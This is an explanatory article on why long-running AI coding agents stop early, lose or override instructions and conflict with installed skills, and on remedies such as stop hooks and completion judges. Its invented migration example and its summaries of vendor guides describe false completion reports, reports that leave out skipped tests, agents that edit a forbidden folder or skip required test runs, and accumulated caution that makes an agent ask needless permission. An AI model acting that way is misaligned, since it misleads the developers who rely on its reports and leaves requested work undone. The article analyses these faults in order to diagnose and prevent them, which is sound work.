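# Why AI agents on long tasks stop early, disregard instructions and clash with installed skills and plugins

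## What is a long-running agent, and where can its work go wrong?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools in a loop until it ends its turn and hands control back to the user. The tools let it read files, run commands or edit code. A long-running agent does this for hours, mostly on software. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot. Each wraps a model in a *harness*, the software that supplies prompts and tools, runs the loop and manages what the model sees.

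Three faults recur in this kind of work. Agents stop before finishing requested work that they could still do. They break instructions, sometimes because they no longer have them, but sometimes while they still do. They also leave a user's installed add-ons unused, or follow one that conflicts with another instruction. Developers know about at least the first fault. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* lists "finishing long tasks" among the topics for its recent Fable 5.1 and 5.2 models, and "early stopping in long agent prompts" for Haiku 5.5. These headings don't show how often the models stop early, and models from companies that publish less may do so just as often.

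### The agent loop

A message from the user starts the loop. Anthropic describes the loop's steps in the documentation for its Agent SDK, a package for building agents on the same loop as Claude Code. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes nearly the same steps for OpenAI's Codex.

1. The harness sends the model its instructions, a list of the available tools and the conversation so far.
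2. The model replies with text, with one or more tool calls, or with both. A tool call is a structured request, such as a command to run.
3. The harness runs the requested tools and appends the results to the conversation.
4. The harness sends the longer conversation back to the model, which replies again.
5. When a reply contains no tool call, the loop ends and the user sees the text.

Anthropic's example is a request to fix the failing tests in auth.ts. The model calls a tool to run the tests, and three fail. It reads the source file and the test file, edits the source, and runs the tests again, and they pass. The model then reports the fix in a sentence with no tool call, which ends the run.

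Bolin uses *turn* to mean everything the agent does between receiving a user message and handing control back. Anthropic's SDK pages use the word for a single pass through the loop, so the "four turns" in their auth.ts example make up one turn in Bolin's sense.

At step 5, the basic loop continues if the reply includes a tool call and ends the turn if it doesn't, whether or not the work is finished. If the model writes "Next I'll update the remaining files" without attaching a tool call, those files stay as they are until somebody sends another message. Bolin notes that a turn can also end with a question to the user. GitHub describes its command-line harness as "purely mechanical" and adds, "The model is the decision-maker for when to stop."

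The labels that harnesses give to the end of a model's turn can mislead. Strands Agents' *Agent Loop*, the documentation of another framework for building agents, calls it "the normal successful termination", but an agent that quits halfway through a job gets the same label. GitHub is more careful and separates "idle" from "task complete". Its "idle" signal means only that the agent has stopped processing and can take another message.

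### What the model sees

The model does not remember the previous pass. Bolin explains that in Codex, each request includes the whole conversation again, and a single turn may involve hundreds of tool calls. All of it has to fit in the *context window*, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. Developers measure that text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Many authors contribute to the text in the window.

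| In the context | Who writes it | When it enters |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The maker of the harness, or a developer who builds on it | With every request |
| Tool definitions | The maker of the harness and the providers of connected tools | With every request, or on demand |
| Instruction files | The user, the team or the employer | At the start of a session; some files only when the agent opens the folder they belong to |
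| Skill descriptions | The author of each skill | At the start of a session |
| Notes from earlier sessions | The model | At the start of a session |
| User messages | The user | Whenever the user sends one |
| Replies and tool calls | The model | On every pass |
| Tool results | Whoever wrote the file, program or web page | After every tool call |
| Summaries | Usually the model | When the window is nearly full |

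*Instruction files* are files of rules, with names such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, that the harness loads into each session. Anthropic describes them as "context, not enforced configuration", so a rule in CLAUDE.md has an effect only to the extent that the model follows it. Codex ranks its material by role, with system first, then developer, user and assistant. According to Bolin, Codex puts the user's standing instructions in the user role, below the developer messages that describe file permissions and network access.

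A *skill* is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts. The model first sees a short description of the skill and loads the full instructions when they seem relevant. A *plugin* is an installable package that can add skills, commands, tools and other parts to a harness. Installing a plugin can therefore put text by another author in front of the model.

Tool results can fill much of the context window. Reading one large file can use thousands of tokens, and Anthropic estimates that a single debugging session uses tens of thousands. When the window is nearly full, the harness performs *compaction*, replacing the earlier part of the session with a summary so that work can continue. Claude Code keeps the most recent exchanges and summarises the older ones. Codex at first had the model write a plain summary when the user requested it. It now compacts automatically and gets back a shorter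 list of items, one of which is encrypted, so users cannot read everything the model carries forward.

The *effort level* controls how much a model thinks and how many tokens it uses. Anthropic suggests low effort for simple jobs such as listing files. A *subagent* is a helper agent with its own context window. It does part of the task and returns only its final response, which saves space in the main agent's context window. But if a subagent wrongly reports success, the main agent has only that report to rely on unless it checks the work.

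A *hook* is a script that the harness runs at a fixed point, such as just before a tool call or when the agent tries to stop. Hooks run outside the model, so a hook that blocks edits to a folder works regardless of what is in the model's context. Anthropic calls instructions in CLAUDE.md "advisory" and hooks "deterministic".

### A migration of 40 files

An invented example shows where the work can go wrong. A team that runs an online shop has to move 40 code files from an old database library to a new one. The team's CLAUDE.md has a standing rule to run the tests after converting each file. In the opening message to the agent, the developer adds a second rule to leave the `billing` folder alone, because another team owns it. The developer has also installed a skill called `db-migration`, which contains the team's conversion steps, a script that searches for leftover calls to the old library,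 and advice to run the tests once, after the last file.

If each file takes about five passes through the loop (read, edit, test, repair, test again), the job needs about 200 passes, ideally in one turn.

*Early stopping* means ending a turn while requested work remains that the agent could still do. Here the agent might convert 23 files and write that it will now continue with the other 17, but make no tool call, so the turn ends with those files untouched. A worse variant is *false completion*, in which the agent reports unfinished or unchecked work as done, such as by writing "All 40 files migrated, tests passing." It is worse because the developer can't see from the report what is missing.

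In another run the agent gets through all the files, but the context window fills up around file 18. The compaction summary lists the converted files and a few quirks of the new library but omits the rule about `billing`. At file 31 the agent finds that a shared helper in `billing` is causing an error, and edits it. This is *instruction loss*, failing to follow an instruction because it has left the context or no longer influences the model. Anthropic warns that compaction may drop specific instructions from early in a conversation, and recommends CLAUDE.md for persistent rules because the harness reinserts that file with every request. Anthropic also writes that Claude may start "forgetting" earlier instructions as the window fills, even while those instructions are still in the context.

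The rule about tests is in CLAUDE.md, so compaction should not remove it, but the agent may still break it. Suppose it runs the tests after every file up to the twelfth, then only after every fifth file. When the developer asks what the rule is, the agent states it correctly. This is *instruction override*, which means acting against an instruction that is still in the context and that the model can restate. Override is harder to distinguish from loss than the definitions suggest, because the developer's question itself brings the rule back to the model's attention.

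The skill can fail in two ways. The agent may not load it and instead convert the files from general knowledge, so the search script never runs and old calls remain in a few files. Or the agent may load the skill, which advises testing once at the end, and be unable to follow both that advice and CLAUDE.md. If it tests at the end, a developer who has never read the skill's text would think it had simply disobeyed. The developer needs the *trace*, the full record of a run with its messages, tool calls, results and any visible reasoning, to tell these cases apart.

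### Failures with other causes

A migration may be unfinished because the agent lacked the ability or the task was impossible, rather than because the agent stopped early. For example, file 24 may rely on a feature that the new library lacks, and the agent may have tried a dozen workarounds without success. A developer can check by typing "continue". If the agent then converts the remaining 17 files, it was able to do so all along. If it fails, the developer has learned less, because a cluttered context can also make a capable model perform badly.

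Error codes often show whether a usage limit or a crash ended a run. With Anthropic's SDK, a developer can cap the number of passes or the money spent, and a run that hits a cap ends with a specific error code. A crash produces a different one. In the auth.ts example, a cap of two passes would have ended the run before the edit, even though the model had done nothing wrong. The SDK also records why the model stopped generating: `max_tokens` when it reached the limit on output length, `refusal` when it declined the request, and `end_turn` when it finished normally. An agent that stops at file 23 and promises to continue produces `end_turn`, as does one that has finished the job. Developers can therefore use the codes to rule out several other explanations, but not to confirm that the work is complete.

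Deliberate refusals are different because the model is declining work that it judges it should not do. It can also decline in ordinary prose, which a reader can identify only by looking at the message itself. A denied permission is another legitimate reason to stop. Anthropic says that when the harness denies a tool call, Claude typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. If the denied step was the only way forward, reporting that is correct. Bugs in the harness can look like any of these patterns.

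The term "early stopping" can also be confusing. Here it refers to a fault, but elsewhere it names two techniques. Some researchers use it for deliberately abandoning a run that is bound to fail, to save time and money, and in neural network training it has long meant halting before a model overfits its data.

### How long the tasks have become

None of this mattered much when agents worked for a few minutes while a user watched. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks the change with a measure called the time horizon. As described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, mostly by paying skilled people to do it, and runs each agent on each task six times. It then fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives the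 agent a 50% chance of success.

The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it would take a person, not how long an agent can run by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent also won't necessarily succeed on half its attempts at every task as long as its horizon. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

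In March 2025, the longest tasks AI models could finish took a person about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on November 20 and added much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites the news site The Information and reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal notes that most of the human times in the updated task set are estimates, which makes the figure uncertain, but the growth since early 2025 is far too large for that uncertainty to explain.

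Ordinary work is harder to measure. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-style extrapolations with data on real use inside OpenAI and Google, at a success rate of 80%, and finds the extrapolations 33 and 41 times too long. Faisal reports the underlying real horizons as about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine at Google. These numbers can't be compared directly with the working week, because Faisal gives no success rate for that figure, and a horizon at 80% is always shorter than one at 50%. Naam's comparison also uses reconstructed values. But METR agrees on the direction, having found that agents do worse on messier tasks than on its own, which are self-contained and well specified. METR also adjusts the harness on a small practice set to remove spurious failures before it measures a model. A developer with a 40-file migration gets no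 such tuning. Neither set of figures separates the jobs an agent could not do from those it abandoned or did against instructions.

Longer tasks also give an agent more occasions to stop, because any pass through the loop can produce a reply without a tool call. If each pass has a probability *p* of producing one prematurely, the agent gets through *n* passes with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For the 200 passes of the migration, the chance of reaching the last file in a single turn is 13% if *p* is 1% and 82% if *p* is 0.1%. Real passes are not independent, and the risk is presumably higher at the end of a file than in the middle of an edit. Still, an agent that stops early too rarely for anyone to notice in ten-pass bug fixes can stop early in most 200-pass runs.

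## How and why do agents stop before the work is done?

Every early stop happens when the agent sends a reply with no tool call, but the text of that reply varies widely. Anthropic's guides to its recent models together describe six kinds of reply. Each example below comes from the invented 40-file migration and is the agent's last message in a turn that should have continued.

| Form | Example of the agent's last message |
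|---|---|
| Promise with no tool call | "I've converted 23 files. Next, I'll update the checkout module." |
| Request for permission already given | "I know what has to change in file 24. Shall I apply it?" |
| List of what remains | "Converted: 23 files. Still to do: the 17 files below." |
| Giving up at an ordinary obstacle | "The test run timed out, so I've left things here." |
| Offer to continue in a new session | "This session is getting long. I can write a summary for a fresh one." |
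| False completion | "The whole shop now uses the new library and every test passes." (The agent never ran the tests for the last six files.) |

A false completion gives the developer no reason to reply. After any other kind of early stop, the agent's message shows that work is left, and a developer who reads it can type "continue". Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* says that this is enough after an empty promise or a needless question. The developer still loses time, especially when nobody is watching. An agent that asks "Shall I apply it?" at eleven at night will have done nothing more by morning.

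An agent can also do only part of the job. According to the same guide, Fable 5 can "trim its own work" in very long sessions. The migration agent might convert the 31 files behind the shop's website, skip nine maintenance scripts, and report that the website now runs on the new library. That report would be accurate, but it would leave out that nearly a quarter of the files haven't been converted.

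Whether a pause is a fault depends on what the agent could still do and whether a person is following its work. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* points out that needing a person to reply "go ahead" suits pair programming, where the person follows each step, but holds the model back on long jobs. If tests time out, an agent can usually rerun them or run them in smaller batches, but if it needs a password that only the developer knows, it should stop and ask.

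User complaints show what these stops look like from outside, but not how common they are. In *Agent interrupted mid-task*, a post on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a user describes an agent that writes a to-do list and stops just before the next item. The model may have promised the next step without making a tool call, but a fault in the product is at least as likely, because the trouble began that same day and affected more than one model. In *Claude Opus 4.5 keeps hanging in agent mode*, another Cursor user had to ask the agent to continue every day, and it would usually hang again. A reply in the thread traced a very similar case to a network conflict involving a VPN, which would stop the agent without the model having ended its turn.

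### What developers report about particular models

Anthropic's guide to Fable 5 describes two rare ways the model stops early. Deep into a long session, it can occasionally write "I'll now run X" without running it, or ask permission when it already has what it needs to proceed. In very long sessions, it can also suggest starting a new session or offer to summarise and hand over. Even so, the guide says the model can complete runs that last several days.

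The Fable 5 guide also mentions fabricated status reports. Anthropic tried an instruction that tells the model to check each claim of progress against a tool result from the session. The instruction "nearly eliminated" the fabrications, even on tasks Anthropic had designed to provoke them. Anthropic doesn't give the rate with or without the instruction, and a rate on such tasks would be weak evidence of the rate on ordinary ones.

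Anthropic drops the word "rare" for Fable 5.1 and writes that the model "sometimes" describes its next step instead of taking it, or asks about a step that the original request already covered. It advises developers to add a nudge against this for complex background jobs. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* also says "sometimes", but describes other ways of stopping. The model may list the unfinished work, offer to carry on, or give up after a routine problem, such as a command timing out.

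These three guides don't establish that the problem is getting worse. They use words like "rare" and "sometimes" rather than measurements. Later models may also have been given longer unattended jobs, and Anthropic may have become better at spotting the problem.

A model can get better at long tasks and still stop early in some of them. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* says that Opus 5.5 sustains long work better than Opus 5, and gives the example of migrating a large code base with little oversight. Osmani (2026), in *Getting the most out of Opus 5.5 in Claude and Claude Code*, agrees that it works for longer on its own. But Anthropic's guide also has an entry for an unattended agent that "stops partway through a long task after reporting progress".

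The detail about reporting progress suggests that some stops may be progress reports that ended the turn by accident, since a report sent without a tool call ends the turn. Anthropic doesn't make this connection itself, but the Fable 5 guide suggests giving agents a separate tool for messages that the user must see, so that an agent can deliver one without ending its turn.

OpenAI's *Model guidance* has a different emphasis. It covers GPT-5.5, which is older than the current GPT-6.2 models, and does not list early stopping among the model's five changes in behaviour. It tells developers to define success criteria and stopping rules for long-running work, and to specify when a coding agent should continue and when it should ask for help. One of its sample prompts tells the model to prefer making progress over stopping for clarification when the request is clear enough to attempt.

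Several of its other samples guard against the opposite fault, which is continuing to search after finding enough information. One tells the model to ask itself after each result whether it can now answer the core request, and to answer if it can. That works for a question with a single answer, but if a developer copied the rule into an agent with 40 files to convert, it would give the agent a reason to stop before converting them all.

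A report can also mislead by what it leaves out. Suppose the migration agent can't find the settings file for the test database, skips the tests that need it, and reports only the tests that passed. The report contains no false statement, but the developer will assume the work has been checked. In sample prompts meant to prevent this, OpenAI asks GPT-5.5 to give the reason if it can't run its checks, and Anthropic asks Fable 5 to mention any step it skipped. Neither company says in its guide how often the models leave such things out.

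### Concern about running out of context

Developers have proposed several causes of early stopping, some with better evidence than others. The best-tested is the model's estimate of how much room is left in its context window.

The history begins with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Cognition called the first model it had seen that was aware of its own context window. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025), about adapting its coding agent to the model, reports that the model summarised its progress, took shortcuts and left tasks incomplete as it neared what it took to be the limit, even with plenty of room left. It consistently underestimated how many tokens remained, though its estimates were very precise. Cognition called this behaviour "context anxiety", though no one has detected an actual feeling of anxiety.

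Cognition first tried prompting. A reminder at the start of the conversation was not enough, so it had to add another at the end. It then switched to a version of the model with a one-million-token window but capped use at 200,000 tokens, and the model behaved normally.

This comes close to a controlled experiment. A larger nominal window should not have helped if a cluttered context had caused the shortcuts, because the agent still filled no more than 200,000 tokens. The estimate itself therefore seems to have caused them. However, Cognition published no figures for the comparison, and it worked with only one model in one product.

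Anthropic ran into the same behaviour with Sonnet 4.5. Its 2026 account of a harness for building whole applications says that compaction alone was not enough, because it doesn't give the agent a clean slate. The harness had to clear the context entirely and start a fresh agent with handover notes. The behaviour had largely disappeared in the next model, Opus 4.5. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* goes further, saying that it was "gone" on the same harness and the resets had become "dead weight". Long sessions therefore produce the behaviour only in models that are prone to it.

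Fable 5 showed a milder version of this behavior, suggesting that the user start a new session. Anthropic reports that these suggestions appear most often when the harness shows the model a countdown of remaining tokens, and advises developers to avoid showing one where they can. The wording "most often" suggests that someone compared cases, but Anthropic gives no numbers.

Newer advice seems to conflict with Cognition's million-token trick. Martin (2026), in *Unhobbling agent harnesses*, a post on Anthropic's developer blog, lists "hiding or distorting resource signals" among common mistakes in harness design, and the trick distorts such a signal. It was a good fix for a model that misread its budget, but a model that reads its budget correctly could use the true figure to plan. A countdown may not affect current models as it affected Fable 5, so developers would have to test it.

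An accurate countdown might not be enough to make an agent stop at the right point. Ramp Labs gave GPT-5.4 an initial budget of 50,000 tokens for each task in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and concluded that models were poor judges of when their own work justified using more tokens. The test covered decisions about token use, not early stops. Ramp also sells software for controlling company spending, so it has an interest in its further conclusion that someone else should control the budget.

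### Low effort

Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 is more likely to stop early at `low` and `medium` effort than at higher levels. Anthropic probably observed this, since it can run the same model at every level. But it publishes no figures, so the difference between `medium` and `high` could be large or small.

The mechanism is less certain. The effort level changes how many tool calls a model makes as well as how much it thinks. An early stop is a reply with no tool call, so a setting that reduces tool calls could easily make early stops more common. At `low`, Fable 5.1 also calls search tools less often than Fable 5 does and more often answers from memory. This suggests that early stops and reduced searching may have the same cause, but neither guide says so.

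Fable 5.2 defaults to `high` on Anthropic's API, while Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both default to `medium`. Anthropic warns that the same level name can stand for different amounts of thinking in different models. In its tests, Opus 5.5 at `medium` matched or beat Opus 5 at `high` on multistep coding work, so the lower default doesn't necessarily make Opus 5.5 stop early.

The Fable 5.2 guide recommends `low` for fast subagents, but `low` is one of the levels at which it reports more early stops. In the migration, a main agent that gives ten files each to four subagents could receive four confident summaries that together cover only 34 of the 40 files. Anthropic advises using its text against early stopping for agentic work at `low` or `medium`, which would include these subagents.

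Raising the effort level isn't a complete fix. On Anthropic's internal coding evaluations, going from `high` to `xhigh` raised Fable 5.2's scores only slightly and used many more tokens. OpenAI warns that if a task has conflicting instructions or weak stopping criteria, more effort can lead GPT-5.5 to overthink and search unnecessarily.

### Caution that builds up

Agents that work on one project for weeks collect rules. Developers add a line to the instruction file after a mishap, and agents that can keep notes write reminders for later sessions. The Fable 5.2 guide has a section on keeping caution "from piling up", for agents that "ask for approvals they don't need, or hold back routine work". Its remedies include deleting lines from the system prompt and from the agents' notes and rules.

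This could happen in the migration. After an agent broke the checkout page last month, the developer wrote, "Ask before changing shared code." A note from an earlier session reads, "The user was annoyed by a long test run. Check first." A third rule, copied from another project, requires confirmation before any database command. Each rule made sense at the time. But nearly every file in this migration touches shared code, needs a test run and involves the database, so an agent that follows all three rules will ask for permission about 40 times.

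Such an agent is following its instructions, even though it looks like one that asks needless questions out of habit. The developer can tell the difference by running the same task without the accumulated notes. If the questions disappear, the notes caused them.

Notes can also be lopsided, since people tend to write rules only after something goes wrong. The Fable 5 guide advises recording "corrections and confirmed approaches alike" and deleting notes that turn out to be wrong. A memory kept that way would contain some evidence that routine actions are fine.

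There is moderate evidence that accumulated caution makes agents stop early. Anthropic considers the pattern important enough to document for its newest model, and the proposed mechanism is simple, but Anthropic doesn't compare agents with and without the extra rules. Martin reports that Claude Code dropped over 80% of its system prompt, including many fixed rules, for models like Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on coding evaluations. So newer models don't need many of the old rules, but this doesn't show that the rules had been making agents stop.

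### Poor judgement of the agent's own work

False completion has a more obvious explanation. The agent judges the work to be finished when it isn't. Anthropic found that agents asked to evaluate their own work tend to praise it confidently, even when a person can see that it is mediocre. This tendency was strongest in design, where no test can determine whether the work is good, but Anthropic also saw poor judgement on tasks with checkable results.

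Its main example compares two attempts at the same program. Anthropic asked Opus 4.5 to create a 2D retro game maker, once with a single agent and once with a harness that added a planner and a separate evaluator, which clicked through the running program as a user would. The single agent's program looked about right when opened, but the games didn't work. Characters appeared on the screen but didn't respond to the controls. The harness produced a playable game but cost more than 20 times as much.

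The comparison used only one attempt each, and the planner had also expanded a one-sentence request into a list of 16 features, so we can't tell how much the evaluator contributed. The evaluator's logs are more informative because they contain specific faults in work that the agent had already assessed and handed over.

The evaluator was also too lenient at first. In early runs it found real problems, then reasoned that they were minor and approved the work. Anthropic needed several rounds of tuning to correct this. Since a separate evaluator was lenient too, bias towards one's own work can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic's explanation is that language models are generally lenient towards text and code written by language models. It found it easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make an agent critical of its own work.

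Agents can also misjudge work they inherit. *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, a summary of an earlier Anthropic post, describes later sessions that find existing progress and wrongly declare the whole project finished. A new session starts with no memory of earlier ones. If it opens a project with 35 converted files and a passing test suite, it has to look for the five files that still need converting. The summary also describes agents that mark features as complete after narrow tests, without trying them as a user would.

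Anthropic's test of fabricated status reports with Fable 5 suggests that the agent can tell when work is unfinished but doesn't check. Instructing the model to compare each claim with a tool result removed nearly all the false claims, even though the instruction added no information about the task and only directed the model to results already in the session. When the evidence is missing, as with a test that no one has run, the comparison still shows that the claim has no support.

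Sometimes nobody has defined what counts as finished. When Anthropic removed the planner from its harness, the agent started building directly from the short request and produced a program with fewer features. Osmani advises users to tell Opus 5.5 what counts as done, and OpenAI gives similar advice for GPT-5.5. If a request is vague and the agent stops after completing a reasonable interpretation of it, the agent arguably hasn't stopped early.

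Newer models check more of their work, and Martin says that Claude models began doing so without being asked with Opus 5. On a small benchmark of 44 support tickets, telling Opus 5.5 to look up the order again after any refund or escalation raised its cost by about 23% without improving performance. A reviewer that checked every tool call raised the cost by about 89% and didn't improve accuracy either. These results are a good reason to drop the extra checks from a support desk. But a support ticket is a short job and looking up an order is an easy check, so the results are a poor guide to whether an agent will report a 200-pass migration correctly.

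### Training that rewards checking in or brevity

The last proposed cause is training. Developers train models partly by rewarding some responses over others, and in a conversation it is often good to ask before acting and to keep answers short. If training rewarded these habits, a model might carry them into unattended work, where they do harm. This is plausible but conjectural. The guides to these models describe the behaviour and how to correct it, but don't trace it to any particular reward.

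A comparison by Anthropic fits the idea. It ran Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 on the same harness, and only Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up early as its context filled. The difference must come from the models, and so broadly from how Anthropic made them, but this is still far from identifying a reward that caused it.

Anthropic's suggested prompt for Fable 5.1 opens by telling the model that it is working autonomously and that the user is not watching and can't answer questions. Anthropic says this opening accounts for much of the prompt's effect. If the model stopped because it couldn't do the next step, the user's absence should make no difference. So at least some of the stops appear to be check-ins that depend on the expectation that someone will reply. This is consistent with either a habit learned from conversations or a sensible policy of asking whenever it takes little time or effort.

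There is less evidence that a general tendency toward short output causes agents to stop early. Anthropic reports that effort level barely changes the length of Fable 5.2's replies but does change how often the model stops early. If that tendency caused the stops, reply length and early stopping should vary together more closely.

Cognition noticed that Sonnet 4.5 ran more tool calls in parallel early in its context window and became more cautious near the limit. It inferred that training had made the model aware of how many tokens its tool calls would produce, but this is a guess based on the model's behaviour, made without access to its training. A developer with that access could test the effect of training properly by training two copies of a model that differ only in the reward for checking in, then giving both the same long tasks.

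### How a small risk grows over a long run

Small risks compound over the migration's 200 passes. If each pass has a 0.5% risk of a wrongful stop, about 63% of runs will have at least one (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). The chance of avoiding one falls to half after about 138 passes. For 90% of runs to finish without help, the risk would have to drop to about 0.05% per pass, or one wrongful stop in every 1,900 passes.

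If a developer is there to type "continue" after each stop, the same 0.5% means one interruption per run on average (200 × 0.005 = 1), which is a small nuisance during the day. Overnight, a single stop can waste most of the run because nobody is there to restart the agent. The 0.5% is only an illustration, since Anthropic's guides use words such as "occasionally" and give no rates.

The calculation assumes that every step carries the same risk and that the steps are independent. Neither assumption is likely to be true, but some departures from them matter much more than others.

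How the risk of stopping is spread across a run matters little if the total stays the same. Suppose the agent might stop early only after finishing a file. The migration has 40 such points, and a 2.5% risk at each gives the same total as a 0.5% risk at each of 200 steps. The chance of finishing the migration is then 0.975⁴⁰, or about 36%.

Differences in risk between runs matter a great deal. If half the runs use a setup with no risk and the other half have a 1% risk per step, perhaps because of a lower effort level or a visible countdown, the average risk is still 0.5%. But all of the safe runs and about 13% of the others avoid a wrongful stop, which is 57% overall. The failures all occur in one setup, so a developer who identifies it can remove them all.

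Short tests are misleading if the risk of stopping rises during a run. Such a rise is realistic, since Anthropic says Fable 5's empty promises occur "deep into a long session". Suppose the risk is 0.1% per step for the first 100 steps and 0.9% for the next 100. A developer who tested only 100-step tasks would measure 0.1% and predict that 82% of 200-step runs would finish, but only 37% would.

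## What keeps an agent working, and when should it stop?

The simplest remedy for early stopping is to add a few lines to the system prompt. Anthropic suggests two blocks of text for Fable 5.1. The first begins by telling the model that nobody is watching. It also tells the model to check its last paragraph before ending a turn. If that paragraph is a plan, a question, a list of next steps or a promise, the model should do the work immediately with tool calls. The block also tells the model to retry after errors and not to stop because the session is long.

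This check catches unfinished work only when the agent's message reveals it. In the 40-file migration, "Next, I'll update the checkout module" and "Shall I apply it?" would both fail, but the check would accept "The whole shop now uses the new library and every test passes" even if it were false.

The second block tells the model to treat the whole request as the deliverable. If the model can't complete one part, it should finish every other part, then say what it left out and why. This targets the agent that converts 31 files and reports only on the website. Anthropic recommends using both blocks but says the first alone keeps most of the effect. Anthropic gives no rates, so a developer can't tell how many early stops would remain.

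Osmani suggests a shorter rule for Opus 5.5 in CLAUDE.md. One line tells the model to put status notes in the same message as its next action, so the agent can report progress without ending the turn. Osmani says Opus 5.5 sometimes "stops to report instead of going on", which supports the idea that some early stops are progress reports sent without a tool call.

### Defining "done" and the reasons to pause

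Osmani gives an example of clearly defining when a task is done. The user asks for a set of payment endpoints to be moved to a new client, and the task is done when every endpoint uses the new client, the old client is gone and the tests pass. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* advises against using "always" and "never" for matters of judgement, such as whether to keep iterating.

A finish line can be wrong, though. "All tests pass" would be a poor one for the migration because, while the old library is still installed, the tests may pass after the agent has migrated only 23 files, as the other 17 still work as before. "No file calls the old library" is worse, since the agent could satisfy it only by editing the `billing` folder, which the developer has told it to leave alone. A better finish line is that no file outside `billing` calls the old library, `billing` is unchanged and the full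 test suite passes.

A definition detects nothing by itself, but it gives the agent, a script or a second model something to check.

Anthropic's text for Fable 5.1 allows a pause before a destructive action, for a change of scope that the user must decide, or for input that only the user can provide. If the user is describing a problem or thinking aloud, the model should give its assessment and stop, without fixing anything. If a question comes up during the work, the model should first do everything that doesn't depend on the answer. For example, an agent that needs a password for file 24 would convert the remaining 16 files before asking for it.

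### Hiding the token countdown

Hiding the countdown of remaining tokens from an agent can remove one trigger for early stops, but it doesn't detect unfinished work, and it takes away information the agent could use to plan.

It is doubtful that agents would use that information well. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang et al., 2026) showed five models what they had used so far in a task and asked how much more they would need. In all 20 combinations of model and task environment, the models guessed too low more often than too high. Sonnet 4.5 made a different error, underestimating how much context it had left. A model that underestimates the work ahead would tend to start things it can't finish, while one that underestimates its remaining context would tend to quit too soon. Hiding the countdown makes sense for a model that quits too soon, but it doesn't correct low estimates of the work ahead.

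### Stop hooks and completion judges

When the migration agent tries to end its turn, a stop hook could run the full test suite, search for calls to the old library outside `billing`, and send the agent back to work if a test fails or the search finds any calls. This would catch a false report of completion, however confident the report was.

The hook misses anything its checks don't cover, such as a page with no test. It also keeps the agent working when there is a good reason to stop. If the test database is down, for example, the tests fail every time, and the hook keeps sending the agent back to a problem the agent can't solve. Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* therefore recommends scripts for fixed rules and hooks that consult a model for decisions that need judgement.

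Claude Code's `/goal` command is a ready-made hook of the latter kind. As Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* explains, the user types a completion condition and the agent starts work. At the end of each turn, Claude Code sends the condition and the conversation to a separate small model, which returns one of three verdicts with a short reason:

- **Not yet met:** the agent starts another turn and uses the reason as guidance.
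- **Met:** Claude Code clears the goal.
- **Impossible:** Claude Code clears the goal and records a failure.

The judge can't run commands or open files, so it evaluates only what appears in the conversation. It can detect that the agent never ran the last six tests, but it can't run them. Anthropic advises users to write a condition that the agent's output can demonstrate, such as a test command that exits with code 0. Even then, the judge might mistakenly accept a passing result from before the agent's last edit.

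OpenAI added a command with the same name to Codex, but there the model doing the work decides whether it has finished. Willison (2026), in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, says the feature relies mainly on prompts that Codex inserts at the end of a turn. OpenAI's *Prompting* describes the goal text as both the starting prompt and the completion criteria. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* says the model must compare the objective with evidence such as changed files and test output before it marks a goal complete.

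Sean Brownell of the software company Sprinklr prefers Anthropic's arrangement. He told the technology news site VentureBeat that the model doing the work is the worst judge of whether it is done. Anthropic's experience with its game maker partly supports this, but the separate evaluator there was also too lenient until Anthropic tuned it. Codex has an advantage too, because its working model can rerun a test during the final audit. Neither company's guide includes an error rate for its judge, so it is still unclear which design is better.

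Both harnesses limit how long an agent can keep talking without using tools. Claude Code returns control to the user after several turns in a row without tool use. Codex is stricter and suppresses the next automatic continuation of a goal after just one automatically continued turn without a tool call. An agent that answers the prompt to continue with only another promise can therefore still leave the migration unfinished overnight.

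A goal doesn't change permissions either. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent still waits for approval before any tool call that the settings don't already allow. To let it run unattended, the user also has to turn on auto mode, which removes these approval prompts.

### Restarting the agent in a loop

The Ralph loop is a cruder method in which a script starts an agent with a prompt, waits for it to stop, and starts a new agent with the same prompt. In *Self-Improving Coding Agents*, Osmani describes dividing the work into small tasks that the agents complete one by one. In *Ralph*, one published implementation, each agent begins with an empty context and learns what earlier agents did from the project's version history, a progress file and a list of requirements. The loop runs until every item on the list is complete.

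Early stops do little harm here. If each pass carries the illustrative 0.5% risk of a wrongful stop and each of the 40 files takes five passes, about 97.5% of the files would be finished on the first attempt (0.995⁵ ≈ 0.975). On average, the loop would have to restart work on only one file. No agent works long enough for its context window to become a concern.

The loop can't detect an item that an agent has wrongly marked as complete. The next agent sees the mark but has no memory of the work that led to it. Each new agent also has to use tokens exploring the project. If one item is impossible, the loop will run forever unless the developer limits the number of restarts.

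### How much checking is worth paying for

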